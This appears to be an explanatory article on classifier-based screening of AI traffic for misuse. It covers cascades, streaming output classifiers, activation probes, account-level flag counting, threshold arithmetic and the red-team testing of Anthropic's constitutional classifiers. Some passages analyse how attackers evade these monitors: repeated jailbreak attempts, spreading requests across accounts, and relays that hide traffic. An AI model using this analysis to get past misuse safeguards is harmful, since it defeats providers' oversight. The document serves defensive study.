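# Classifier-based screening of live AI traffic for misuse

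## How live traffic is screened

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, use other, usually smaller models called classifiers to screen conversations for misuse. Each classifier takes a piece of text, or some internal state of the main model, and returns a score for how likely it is to involve a forbidden use such as weapons development or hacking. When the score passes a set threshold, the system may stop the answer immediately, or let it go out and flag the conversation for further review. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies that run them, which have reasons both to advertise their safeguards and to keep the details from attackers.

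### The path of a request

An AI provider has some information about a user before they type anything. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that the company assesses as higher risk get a version of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, that refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. Both companies also loosen some filters for vetted customers whose legitimate work would otherwise trigger them.

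An input classifier then scores the request, before or while the main model answers. The request often includes more than what the user typed. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* that the checks on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, also cover stored memory, web search results, files and content from connected services. A document the student uploaded but never read can therefore trigger a block.

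Some providers arrange their classifiers in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute screens all the traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes a two-tier cascade. A fast classifier first checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, it goes to a second model, trained to reason about safety policy, which determines where the response falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The student's question would almost certainly reach the second tier, though a question about income tax never should.

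Screening continues while the main model writes. An output classifier scores the answer, often token by token (a token is a word or fragment of a word), and can stop it midway. An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request, which helps because a list of temperatures and waiting times could belong to any recipe if read alone. An activation probe uses the numbers that the main model computes internally as it produces each word. OpenAI uses such probes on Astra for higher-risk cases. When patterns in these numbers suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream to the user while a separate check examines the text, then blocks the answer or lets it resume. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new probes for each one.

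If no classifier flags the exchange, the student receives the answer as usual. The conversation normally goes into the provider's logs, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention contract, in which case the provider does not keep prompts and answers and has little or nothing to review later. Where logs exist, further classifiers, and sometimes people, can examine conversations after delivery, which is called asynchronous review. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to look for concerns about the account as a whole. OpenAI also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Combining flags in this way to judge an account or an organisation is called account-level aggregation. At OpenAI, an account that reaches a defined level of risk may go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer, who can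 restrict or close it.

### Why a model that refuses still gets filters

Developers already train models such as Claude and ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests. They also use separate models to screen traffic, mainly because of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that defeat the safeguards for most questions in a domain, because an attacker can use one repeatedly, while an ordinary jailbreak may work for only one question. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training obtain weapons of mass destruction, noted that many effective universal jailbreaks were public and got around the refusals of most models at the time. Refusal training has improved since then.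 OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still fails to refuse about one in twelve of these requests, and an attacker can keep trying.

A classifier helps to the extent that it catches harmful prompts that the main model fails to refuse. If refusal training misses one jailbreak in ten, and a classifier independently misses one in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. That figure is an ideal, because real layers are never quite independent and attackers search for prompts that beat both. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to try to make their failures more independent.

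There are practical reasons too. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers against a new jailbreak within one to ten days, with no major change to the rest of the system. A provider can also switch a classifier off for one vetted laboratory and leave it on for everybody else. (OpenAI has since trained Astra with a refusal boundary that it can tighten for particular accounts, which does some of the same work inside the model.)

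Users cannot easily tell whether a classifier blocked their request or the model itself refused it. According to Anthropic's billing guide for developers, both cases return the same stop reason, "refusal", and only a further field identifies the classifier. Someone who complains about "the filter" may therefore have been refused by the model.

### What a flag does to an innocent user

When a classifier blocks a request before the answer begins, the user gets a refusal and has to rephrase or go elsewhere. The user may also have to pay. Anthropic charges for requests to Fable 5 that its biology classifiers stop before any output, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, so an innocent biologist can be charged without getting an answer. When an output classifier stops an answer midway, the user pays for the request and the text produced up to that point. A delay is milder.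 OpenAI's guide for developers describes it as an initial step for users who may be violating policy. The system holds back the answer while it runs additional checks, and an innocent user who passes them only waits longer.

Fallback sends a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. On Fable 5, the user sees a notice, gets an answer from one of Anthropic's Opus models, and stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless she switches back. If she does, the same filter may fire again because the original question is still in the conversation. Anthropic expects the weaker model to be adequate for most legitimate questions, though users presumably had a reason to choose the stronger one. Anthropic can also steer the main model's answer by adding instructions to its prompt when a classifier suspects that someone is generating spam or malware. An innocent user may then get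 a more guarded reply without knowing why.

Other actions apply to the whole account, which may belong to a company. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. A company that has built an app on the model can therefore lose access because of what its customers typed. It can reduce this risk by attaching an identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the rest. But OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a user blocked by mistake stays blocked.

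Human review takes some privacy from an innocent user, who may never learn of it. Suspension takes away the tool and disrupts any work that depends on it. OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a domain where attackers and defenders use the same techniques. A report to the authorities is the most serious step, since the provider cannot call off a police investigation once it has begun. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, lists the ability to escalate to law enforcement "when appropriate" as an example of how to respond to a compromised safeguard. This example does not show how often the company escalates cases.

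### Fast filters and slow review

A filter that blocks has to run on all the traffic it protects while users wait. Anthropic describes processing trillions of tokens while limiting both computing costs and interference with benign content. Even a small model takes noticeable time and energy. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, timed a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia B300 processor at 2.15 milliseconds per token for a single user. Sharing the processor among sixteen users cut the energy per token by about two thirds but tripled each user's wait. They measured text generation, not screening, and their company designs chips meant to solve this problem, but a classifier that follows an answer token by token faces a similar trade-off between energy and waiting time.

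Providers respond by keeping the blocking classifiers small, which may make them less robust. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its production classifiers were smaller than the ones outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking, and that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the tested one.

Because review after delivery can take more time, Anthropic expects that its monitoring classifiers can outperform the real-time ones. A reviewer can use a larger model, spend minutes on a case, and look back across weeks of activity. Looking back matters because, as OpenAI points out, a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. A provider can also flag more freely in review, since a wrong flag takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a wrong block deprives a user of an answer. The drawback is that the user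 has already received the answer by the time it is reviewed.

The strictest real-time filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks, where a single good answer might contribute to a catastrophe. Fable 5's classifiers also cover distillation, which is the harvesting of a model's answers to train a copy of it, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin in biology, made up of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. At launch, the company blocked almost all biology queries. Since a revision in August 2026, many more everyday health questions get through, but virology questions still go to Opus 5, which would probably answer a student's question about a cell culture.

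Reviewing conversations afterward can help even against weapons misuse. Anthropic's main scenario is a novice who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, which leaves time to notice him. The company says it is unsure of this, since someone might get a workable plan in one short session and carry it out without further help.

Fraud and covert influence campaigns mostly require the slower method, because each message in them can look ordinary. Any campaign volunteer might ask for twenty friendly comments about a politician, so an influence operation shows only across hundreds of such requests. The Florida radio station WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had described nine influence operations on Claude, with origins ranging from Russia to South Asia, and had argued that it may see an operation while its organisers are still building it, before social media companies can see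 any posts. To detect child sexual abuse material, Anthropic compares digital fingerprints of images uploaded to its own products with databases of known material. This can find copies of images already on record, but new material has to be found in other ways, often through later review.

### From content moderation to weapons filters

In 2022 OpenAI already offered developers a moderation tool that scored text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Filters for weapons knowledge came later. In January 2025 *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, presented classifiers trained on synthetic examples that a model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind that May, and according to its developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, the practice of cutting off an answer midway began with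 the Claude 4 models. OpenAI added its own checks with GPT-5 in August, at first for suspicious biology and chemistry and later for cybersecurity. It has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, and added activation probes with GPT-5.6. The classifiers have also spread beyond flagship models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models that have them, including the small Haiku 5.5.

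### Counting right and wrong flags

Discussions of these systems rely on a few measures that are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a provider screens 10,000 exchanges, 50 of which are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| All | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Recall is the share of harmful traffic that the classifier flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags, 199 of 9,950, or 2%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that scores above the threshold and is therefore flagged, 239 of 10,000, or 2.4%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 239, or about 17%. Precision can be low even when the false-positive rate is low, because harmless exchanges far outnumber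 harmful ones. Lowering the threshold moves exchanges from the second row to the first in both columns, so recall and the false-positive rate both rise.

Published figures measure different things. OpenAI reported recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity for the cascade on GPT-5.6. In biology, checks on the prompt alone reached 87.7% and checks on the answer alone 89.7%, so each must have caught cases that the other missed. OpenAI computed these figures on a deliberately difficult set of examples, some of them synthetic, so they do not measure recall on live traffic. Anthropic reported that its August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, which is a change in the flag rate. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require judging which of the flagged requests were harmless.

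In live service, a provider can review its 239 flags and find that 40 were correct. The ten misses are among the 9,761 unflagged exchanges, which nobody had reason to review, so the provider can only estimate recall and the base rate.

Different kinds of evidence fill in different parts of this table. Arithmetic shows how many flagged users would be innocent at any assumed base rate of misuse. Red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to defeat a safeguard to test it, measures the hours and skill an attacker needs, but not how many attackers there are. Measurements on real traffic give the flag rate and, once someone has checked a sample by hand, the wrong blocks. A provider can collect these measurements before launch through shadow deployment, which means recording the classifier's verdicts without acting on them. Case reports cover misuse that somebody eventually found. Users' complaints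 show which work the wrong blocks interrupt, but nobody has verified that these users are innocent. None of these sources directly counts the ten harmful exchanges that went unflagged.

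## What arithmetic says about thresholds and rare misuse

To see how quickly precision falls as misuse becomes rarer, write b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. The classifier then correctly flags a share bR of all traffic and wrongly flags a share (1 − b)F. Precision is the correct part of the total:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule that turns the chance of a flag given harm (recall) into the chance of harm given a flag (precision). People often confuse the two, and ignoring b is known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

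Suppose, in an invented example, that a provider screens a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, with a recall of 94%.

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 94 | 94 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 6 | 6 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 16% |
| Flags per harmful conversation found | 107 | 6 |

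Better recall would barely change the left-hand column. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful conversations, precision would rise from 0.93% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a twentieth of its current level raises precision about seventeenfold. The rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,600 for half the flags to be right.

The result also depends on the invented figure of 100 harmful conversations in the million. With the same classifier at the lower false-positive rate, precision would be 65% if there were 1,000 harmful conversations and under 2% if there were ten.

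Axelsson made the same calculation for intrusion detection, which means searching computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a recall of 70% at the same false-positive rate, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. He concluded that such systems are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks. He acknowledged that his number of intrusions was a guess, but the conclusion holds for any base rate that low.

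A provider learns very little from the absence of a flag. At the lower false-positive rate in the table, more than 99.999% of unflagged conversations are harmless, but so are 99.99% of all conversations.

### Blocking and reviewing at low precision

A blocking filter with the rates in the left-hand column would interrupt 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 94 harmful ones. With the rates in the right-hand column, it would interrupt 500 harmless conversations. Either could be worthwhile if the misuse is bad enough and the interruption is mild. But a flag at these rates is poor evidence against a person. Even with the right-hand column's rates, a provider that closed an account at every flag would be wrong about five times in six.

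If a human reviewer needs ten minutes per case (also an invented figure), reviewing the flags takes about 1,680 hours at the higher false-positive rate and about 100 hours at the lower one. Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Axelsson looked at research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, and judged that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. He found no experiments on people who watch for computer intrusions.

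Banks have long faced this problem. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on the one an industrial partner uses. Rules that block payments immediately have to be very precise, so that they refuse few genuine payments. A classifier then scores the payments that went through, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest ones. The investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and they may ignore further alerts if too many prove false. The paper's formal model sets the number of alerts to the number the investigators can handle.

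Review also benefits from a higher base rate. Among the flagged conversations in the left-hand column, about one in 107 is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 before screening. This increase is also the statistical reason for arranging classifiers in a cascade.

### A threshold based on costs

One way to choose the threshold is to put a cost on each kind of error. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong flag, C_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular conversation is harmful. A flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so flagging costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Letting the conversation through costs p × C_FN on average. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging is cheaper when

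p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a case of misuse is as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless conversation, the provider should flag conversations that are more than 50% likely to be misuse. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold falls to 1%, so the provider should flag even a conversation that is 98% likely to be harmless.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule and points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In the paper's example, refusing a legitimate customer costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudster is worth $20, and a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of its value. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. The bank can calculate these thresholds because it knows how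 much it would lose.

An AI provider does not know the cost of missing a dangerous question about a pathogen. That cost is the harm of an attack multiplied by the chance that the answer helps cause one, and there is hardly any data on either. If a wrong flag costs $1 and a miss costs $1,000, the threshold for flagging is about a 0.1% chance of harm. If a miss costs $1 million, the threshold falls to about 0.0001%. The average conversation in the invented example has a 0.01% chance of harm, so the provider would then have to flag almost everything. Two people could reasonably disagree by a factor of a thousand about the cost of a miss, and in this example that is the difference between filtering selectively and closing the service.

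Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for rare categories, note that assigning these costs can be "difficult or immoral". One workaround they mention is to base the costs on how common each category is. In the invented example, the cost assigned to a miss would then be 9,999 times that of a wrong flag, because harmless conversations are 9,999 times as common. The threshold would equal the base rate, so the provider would flag every conversation that is more suspicious than average. This method sets a threshold without considering how much damage a miss would do.

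The rule also needs a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Developers commonly train classifiers on a much higher share of harmful examples than live traffic contains. Elkan shows how to correct for this, provided that the harmful training examples resemble harmful traffic and the harmless ones resemble harmless traffic. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the provider has to divide those odds by 9,999, which gives a probability of about 1%. If an attacker words requests unlike anything in the training data, the condition fails and the corrected probability is wrong too.

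### A threshold based on a refusal budget

AI developers mostly set a refusal budget, which limits the share of traffic they will flag, instead of putting a number on the harm a catastrophe would do. They then choose the classifier and threshold that give the highest recall within that limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, explains that an operator can practically stop or escalate only a small fraction of harmless traffic, so a monitor's recall at a chosen false-positive rate is a key measure of its worth. When misuse is rare, the false-positive rate and the flag rate are nearly equal, as in the right-hand column of the table, where they are 0.05% and 0.059%.

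Statisticians call this approach Neyman-Pearson classification, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. It caps one kind of error and minimises the other. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes it as the more natural choice where people cannot agree on how serious each kind of error is, or where weighing one against the other would be morally unacceptable. Both conditions plausibly apply to weapons misuse.

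A provider might score a random sample of 20,000 harmless conversations and set the threshold so that it flags exactly ten, or 0.05%. Because of sampling error, the true rate on all harmless traffic would exceed 0.05% a little under half the time. Feng and colleagues warn about this and describe a method that builds in a margin. In this example, to be about 97% sure of staying within 0.05%, the provider would have to set the threshold so that it flagged only five of the sample.

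In this literature's medical examples, doctors who use the Neyman-Pearson approach cap the graver error, which is telling a sick patient that she is healthy. A refusal budget instead caps the milder error, wrong flags. It does not cap misses, so it limits inconvenience to users without guaranteeing any level of safety. Providers probably cap flags because they can count them every day without having anyone read a conversation, whereas they cannot count misses.

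The Neyman-Pearson method minimizes misses within a false-alarm budget, but it does not determine how large that budget should be or whether the resulting recall is good enough to release the model. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows that the uncapped error can be large, using data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (2015) gives a small example in which capping false alarms at 5% leads to misses 36% of the time. If both errors are equally bad, it would be better to accept about 16% of each, because the cap makes the total error about 29% higher.

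A false-positive budget for all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged. If 1% of traffic concerns biology and all the wrong flags fall there, a false-positive rate of 0.05% over all traffic is a rate of 5% for biology traffic.

A provider's choice of threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a wrong flag. If the least suspicious conversation it flags has a 2% chance of being harmful, the threshold makes sense only if missing a harmful conversation is about 49 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Somebody could ask the provider whether it believes that ratio.

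A provider can use two thresholds instead of one. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies systems that approve payments with low scores, block those with high scores and send those in between to an analyst. Leaving some cases undecided can reduce errors among the rest, as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* also finds, but somebody then has to decide the undecided cases.

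### Repeated attempts

So far each conversation has stood alone, but attackers can try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^n

Suppose that 6% of attempts get past the classifier, as in the invented example, and that the main model answers all of those. An attacker who makes ten attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes fifty has a more than 95% chance. If the provider only blocks attempts, a filter that stops 94% of them just delays a persistent attacker.

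The same formula gives the chance that an attacker is flagged at least once. If the classifier flags each attempt with probability d, that chance is 1 − (1 − d)^n after n attempts. With d at 94%, two attempts produce at least one flag 99.6% of the time. Even a poor monitor that flags 5% of harmful messages will flag at least one message out of fifty 92% of the time. An attacker who succeeds on 6% of his attempts and triggers a flag on all the others collects about 16 flags, on average, before his first success, which gives plenty of warning to a provider that keeps a record of them.

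Harmless users also send many messages, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a defence against people who copy a model by harvesting its answers, acknowledges that error rates per query may understate the risk to heavy users. It tests this with 500 simulated sessions of 50 medical questions each. At the strictest reported threshold, the defence raised no false alarms, though the suspicion scores of the most demanding users, who asked questions rapidly as if cramming for an exam, came close to the threshold. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.6% of sessions, and real users may trigger more false alarms than simulated ones.

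Real attempts are not independent either, and this can change the answer in both directions. Suppose half of all attackers succeed 12% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average is still 6%, but after fifty attempts each, only about half of the attackers have got through, instead of 95%. However, an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak succeeds nearly every time from then on, and if the classifier doesn't detect the jailbreak, it stops flagging him just as he becomes dangerous.

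### Counting flags on an account

A provider that acts on every flag will mostly punish innocent people, but ignoring the flags makes the monitor useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma in computer security, where few users are hackers, and studies policies that wait before responding to a signal. Several AI providers make a similar compromise by using some form of account-level aggregation.

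An invented rule shows how it works. The provider looks at 50 messages from each account and suspends the account if three or more have flags. If flags are independent and each message has a probability p of triggering one, the chance of exactly k flags in n messages is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of n. Adding up the chances for three flags and above gives the chance of suspension.

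| Account | Messages at risk of a flag | Chance of a flag per message | Chance of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 | 0.1% | about 2 in 100,000 |
| Biologist | 50 | 5% | about 46% |
| Attacker | 10 harmful ones | 30% | about 62% |

The rule catches most attackers even though the classifier misses 70% of harmful messages, and it almost never suspends an ordinary user. But the biologist has done nothing wrong, and her chance of suspension is not far below the attacker's. If she sends 500 messages and the provider checks them in ten batches of 50, she will almost certainly lose her account.

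Among a million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to biologists like her and ten to attackers, the rule would suspend about six attackers, 19 ordinary users and 4,600 biologists. The average false-positive rate over all the harmless accounts is about 0.15% per message. If every account had that rate, the rule would suspend only about 60 innocent users, so an estimate based on the average would be far too low. Raising the limit from three flags to five lowers the biologist's chance of suspension to about 10%, but it also lowers the attacker's to 15%, so the provider needs some other information about the biologist, such as proof of where she works.

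The calculation also assumes that one flag does not make another more likely, which is often false. A user may upload a harmless paper that triggers the classifier, and the paper then remains part of the input for every later message in that conversation. Suppose an ordinary user's 50 messages make up five conversations of ten, and that in one conversation out of a thousand the classifier flags all ten messages. The false-positive rate per message is still 0.1%, but one such conversation is enough for suspension, so the risk rises from 2 in 100,000 to about 500 in 100,000. Counting at most one flag per conversation would remove most of the added risk, but it would miss an attacker who does everything in one conversation.

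Correlation can help attackers as well. If the classifier flags every harmful message from 30% of attackers and none from the other 70%, it still detects 30% of harmful messages on average, but the rule catches 30% of attackers instead of 62%.

An attacker can also open more accounts. If he divides his ten harmful messages equally between two accounts, the chance that the provider suspends at least one of them is about 30%, and even then he probably still has the other. If he uses five accounts with two messages each, none of them can reach three flags from his harmful messages. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a defence that tracks users over time, and notes that it depends on a stable identity such as an account. The paper argues that switching accounts has drawbacks for the attacker, since each new account may need its own payment method and verification,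 and the switching may itself look unusual.

Those costs do not stop everyone. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) discusses a relay, a service that passes other people's requests to a model. This relay spread its traffic over thousands of accounts and sent only about six requests a day through each. The invented rule would need more than a week to collect 50 messages from one of these accounts. The paper also proves that if a relay's traffic has exactly the same statistical pattern as the customers behind it, no monitor that sees only the queries can tell them apart. Real relays may not match that closely, for example if one account mixes many customers' sessions.

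A provider also has to decide what to count. Axelsson calls this the unit-of-analysis problem and says he partly avoided it by treating ten log entries as one event. Card companies can count cards, because they want to find the stolen ones. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses data in which about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, and it measures precision over the cards with the most suspicious activity instead of over individual payments. An AI provider would like to count people or organisations, but it sees accounts.

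### Why nobody can read recall off live traffic

A provider can easily estimate precision by having people judge a random sample of its flags, but recall also depends on the misuse the classifier missed, which nobody has reviewed.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that overall accuracy can be misleading. They built a simple keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which people had already marked some 100,000 as toxic. The filter correctly classified nearly 95% of all comments, mostly because the great majority were harmless and it left them alone, but it found only a third of the toxic ones. They could calculate that share because every comment in the collection had a label.

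Toxic comments are also common compared with weapons misuse. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the number of labels needed to estimate recall from a random sample of traffic as roughly

N = R(1 − R) / (w² × b)

where w is the acceptable margin of error, expressed as a standard error. The base rate is in the denominator, so if misuse is ten times rarer, the provider needs ten times as many labels. With a recall of 94%, a base rate of one in 10,000 and a margin of five percentage points, reviewers would have to read about 226,000 conversations. Only about 23 of these would be harmful.

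Finding no misuse in a smaller sample is only weak evidence that the classifier's recall is high. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations from the right-hand column of the first table, they find no misuse about 94% of the time. If recall were only 50%, they would still find none about 61% of the time.

Reviewers can choose what to read more efficiently. Wei and colleagues group comments by a second classifier's score and have people label more from the groups where the answer is least certain. In their simulations, this saved up to half the labelling. Marchant and Rubinstein sample likely cases more often, then give each of those labels a smaller weight so that the estimate is not skewed towards them. Neither method requires the second classifier to be accurate, because people make the final judgement, but a bad one makes the estimate less precise. It is likely to be bad at detecting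 the misuse that matters here, since an attacker who disguises a request well enough to fool the main classifier may fool the second one too. If five of the six misses are hidden among 900,000 conversations that look entirely innocent, a sample of 1,000 from that group has a 99.4% chance of containing none of them.

Fraud investigators face a milder version of this problem because fraud victims complain, which provides labels, though late. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of the fraudulent cards in one real system were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe how the remaining payments are labelled "genuine" by default once enough time has passed without a complaint.

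A person who gets instructions for a weapon from an AI model will not report it to the provider. If an AI company followed the banks' practice of treating unreported cases as innocent, it would label the misuse it missed as harmless, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to keep missing it. Training only on reviewed flags has a different problem, because it leaves out everything the existing classifier doesn't flag. Blocking a request also removes evidence, since the provider may never learn what the person would have done with the answer.

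Deng proves this for any system that approves some cases automatically before their true labels are known. One can always construct two worlds that produce exactly the same observations up to that moment, with every approved case harmless in one and harmful in the other. No analysis of the observed data can tell the two worlds apart without an assumption about the unchecked cases.

His remedy is to audit cases at random, including ones that look innocent, and to assume a limit on how fast the risk can change after an audit. He tested this on three financial datasets with simulated audits. Even when he assumed no change, people had to review between 24% and 46% of cases. For a million conversations, that would mean at least 240,000 reviews, many of them of innocent people's private conversations.

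Providers mostly measure recall on test attacks, which they know are harmful because someone wrote them to be. The result applies to those attacks and similar ones. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which the detectors' recall fell sharply on kinds of attack that were new to them.

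## Red-team tests of the first constitutional classifiers

Between January and May 2025, Anthropic published the results of several red-team tests of its constitutional classifiers. The tests covered an early prototype, a lighter second version, and candidates for the system it deployed that May. Anthropic has since developed a successor that adds only about 1% to computing costs, so the results describe older systems, but they still show in detail how much work it took to get past a classifier.

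### Training on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* calls its written rules a constitution. The one for chemical weapons lists acquiring, producing and spreading certain restricted chemicals as harmful. Its harmless list is much longer and includes high-school chemistry, cleaning products and baking. Ransomware and school shootings are also on the harmless list, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons and other safeguards have to deal with the rest.

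A helpful-only model, which Anthropic trains to answer everything, then writes requests in all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Augmentation then multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. These changes are supposed to preserve the meaning, so each new version keeps the original's label.

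Automated red-teaming adds attacks that a model invents. The researchers gave a helpful-only model descriptions of jailbreak techniques and had it plan whole conversations and then write them. Many of these attacks got a response that never answered the harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse, so the researchers kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer. They balanced these with innocent questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and innocent questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples.

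The last part of the training data is a pool of ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. Adding synthetic examples from the harmless list to this pool improved robustness by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high blocking threshold to stay within its refusal limit, and that threshold lets more attacks through.

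The researchers made the classifiers by fine-tuning language models on this data, which means training existing models further on a particular task. The input classifier reads the prompt inside a written question about whether the prompt is harmful, and predicts how the reply to that question will continue. The researchers also trained the input classifier to block requests for answers in code, because the output classifier sees only the answer and might not understand it.

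### Scoring an unfinished answer

The output classifier has to work while the user is already reading. Call the tokens of an answer t₁ to t_T, and let the label y be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that y = 1 from the T′ tokens it has seen so far. Training minimises this loss:

L = λ × L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′)), summed over T′ = 1 to T

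L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss. It discourages the classifier from fitting the labels too narrowly, and λ sets its weight.

In training, every prefix of an answer gets the label of the whole answer. The opening "First, put on gloves" is labeled harmful if the answer goes on to describe a nerve agent, and harmless if it goes on to describe bleaching a shirt. From the opening alone, the classifier can only estimate how often such openings lead to harmful answers. It is trained to make this estimate because waiting for proof would let the harmful part through.

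The researchers had two ways to calculate the probability from the classifier's raw score z. They could convert each score separately with the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This makes training stable, but it doesn't quite match how the filter works. A live filter stops the answer the first time a score passes the threshold, so the highest score so far is what counts. Training on that running maximum matches live use better, but only the highest-scoring token then provides a training signal, which can make training unstable. They blended the two:

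p = (1 − ω) × σ(z_T′) + ω × (highest σ(z) up to T′)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

The researchers chose the numerical classifier because it made streaming simpler, although a classifier with written output was more accurate. They also checked whether the numerical classifier stopped answers early enough, using 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. The second version of the system blocked 96.7% of them. For the answers that only the output classifier had caught, the researchers cut the text where the score crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the visible part. In 117 cases, about 1.2% of all the attempts, harmful information had already appeared.

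### The prototype test

Anthropic worked with the security company HackerOne to test the prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults. It invited 405 people, nearly all from a pool of 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

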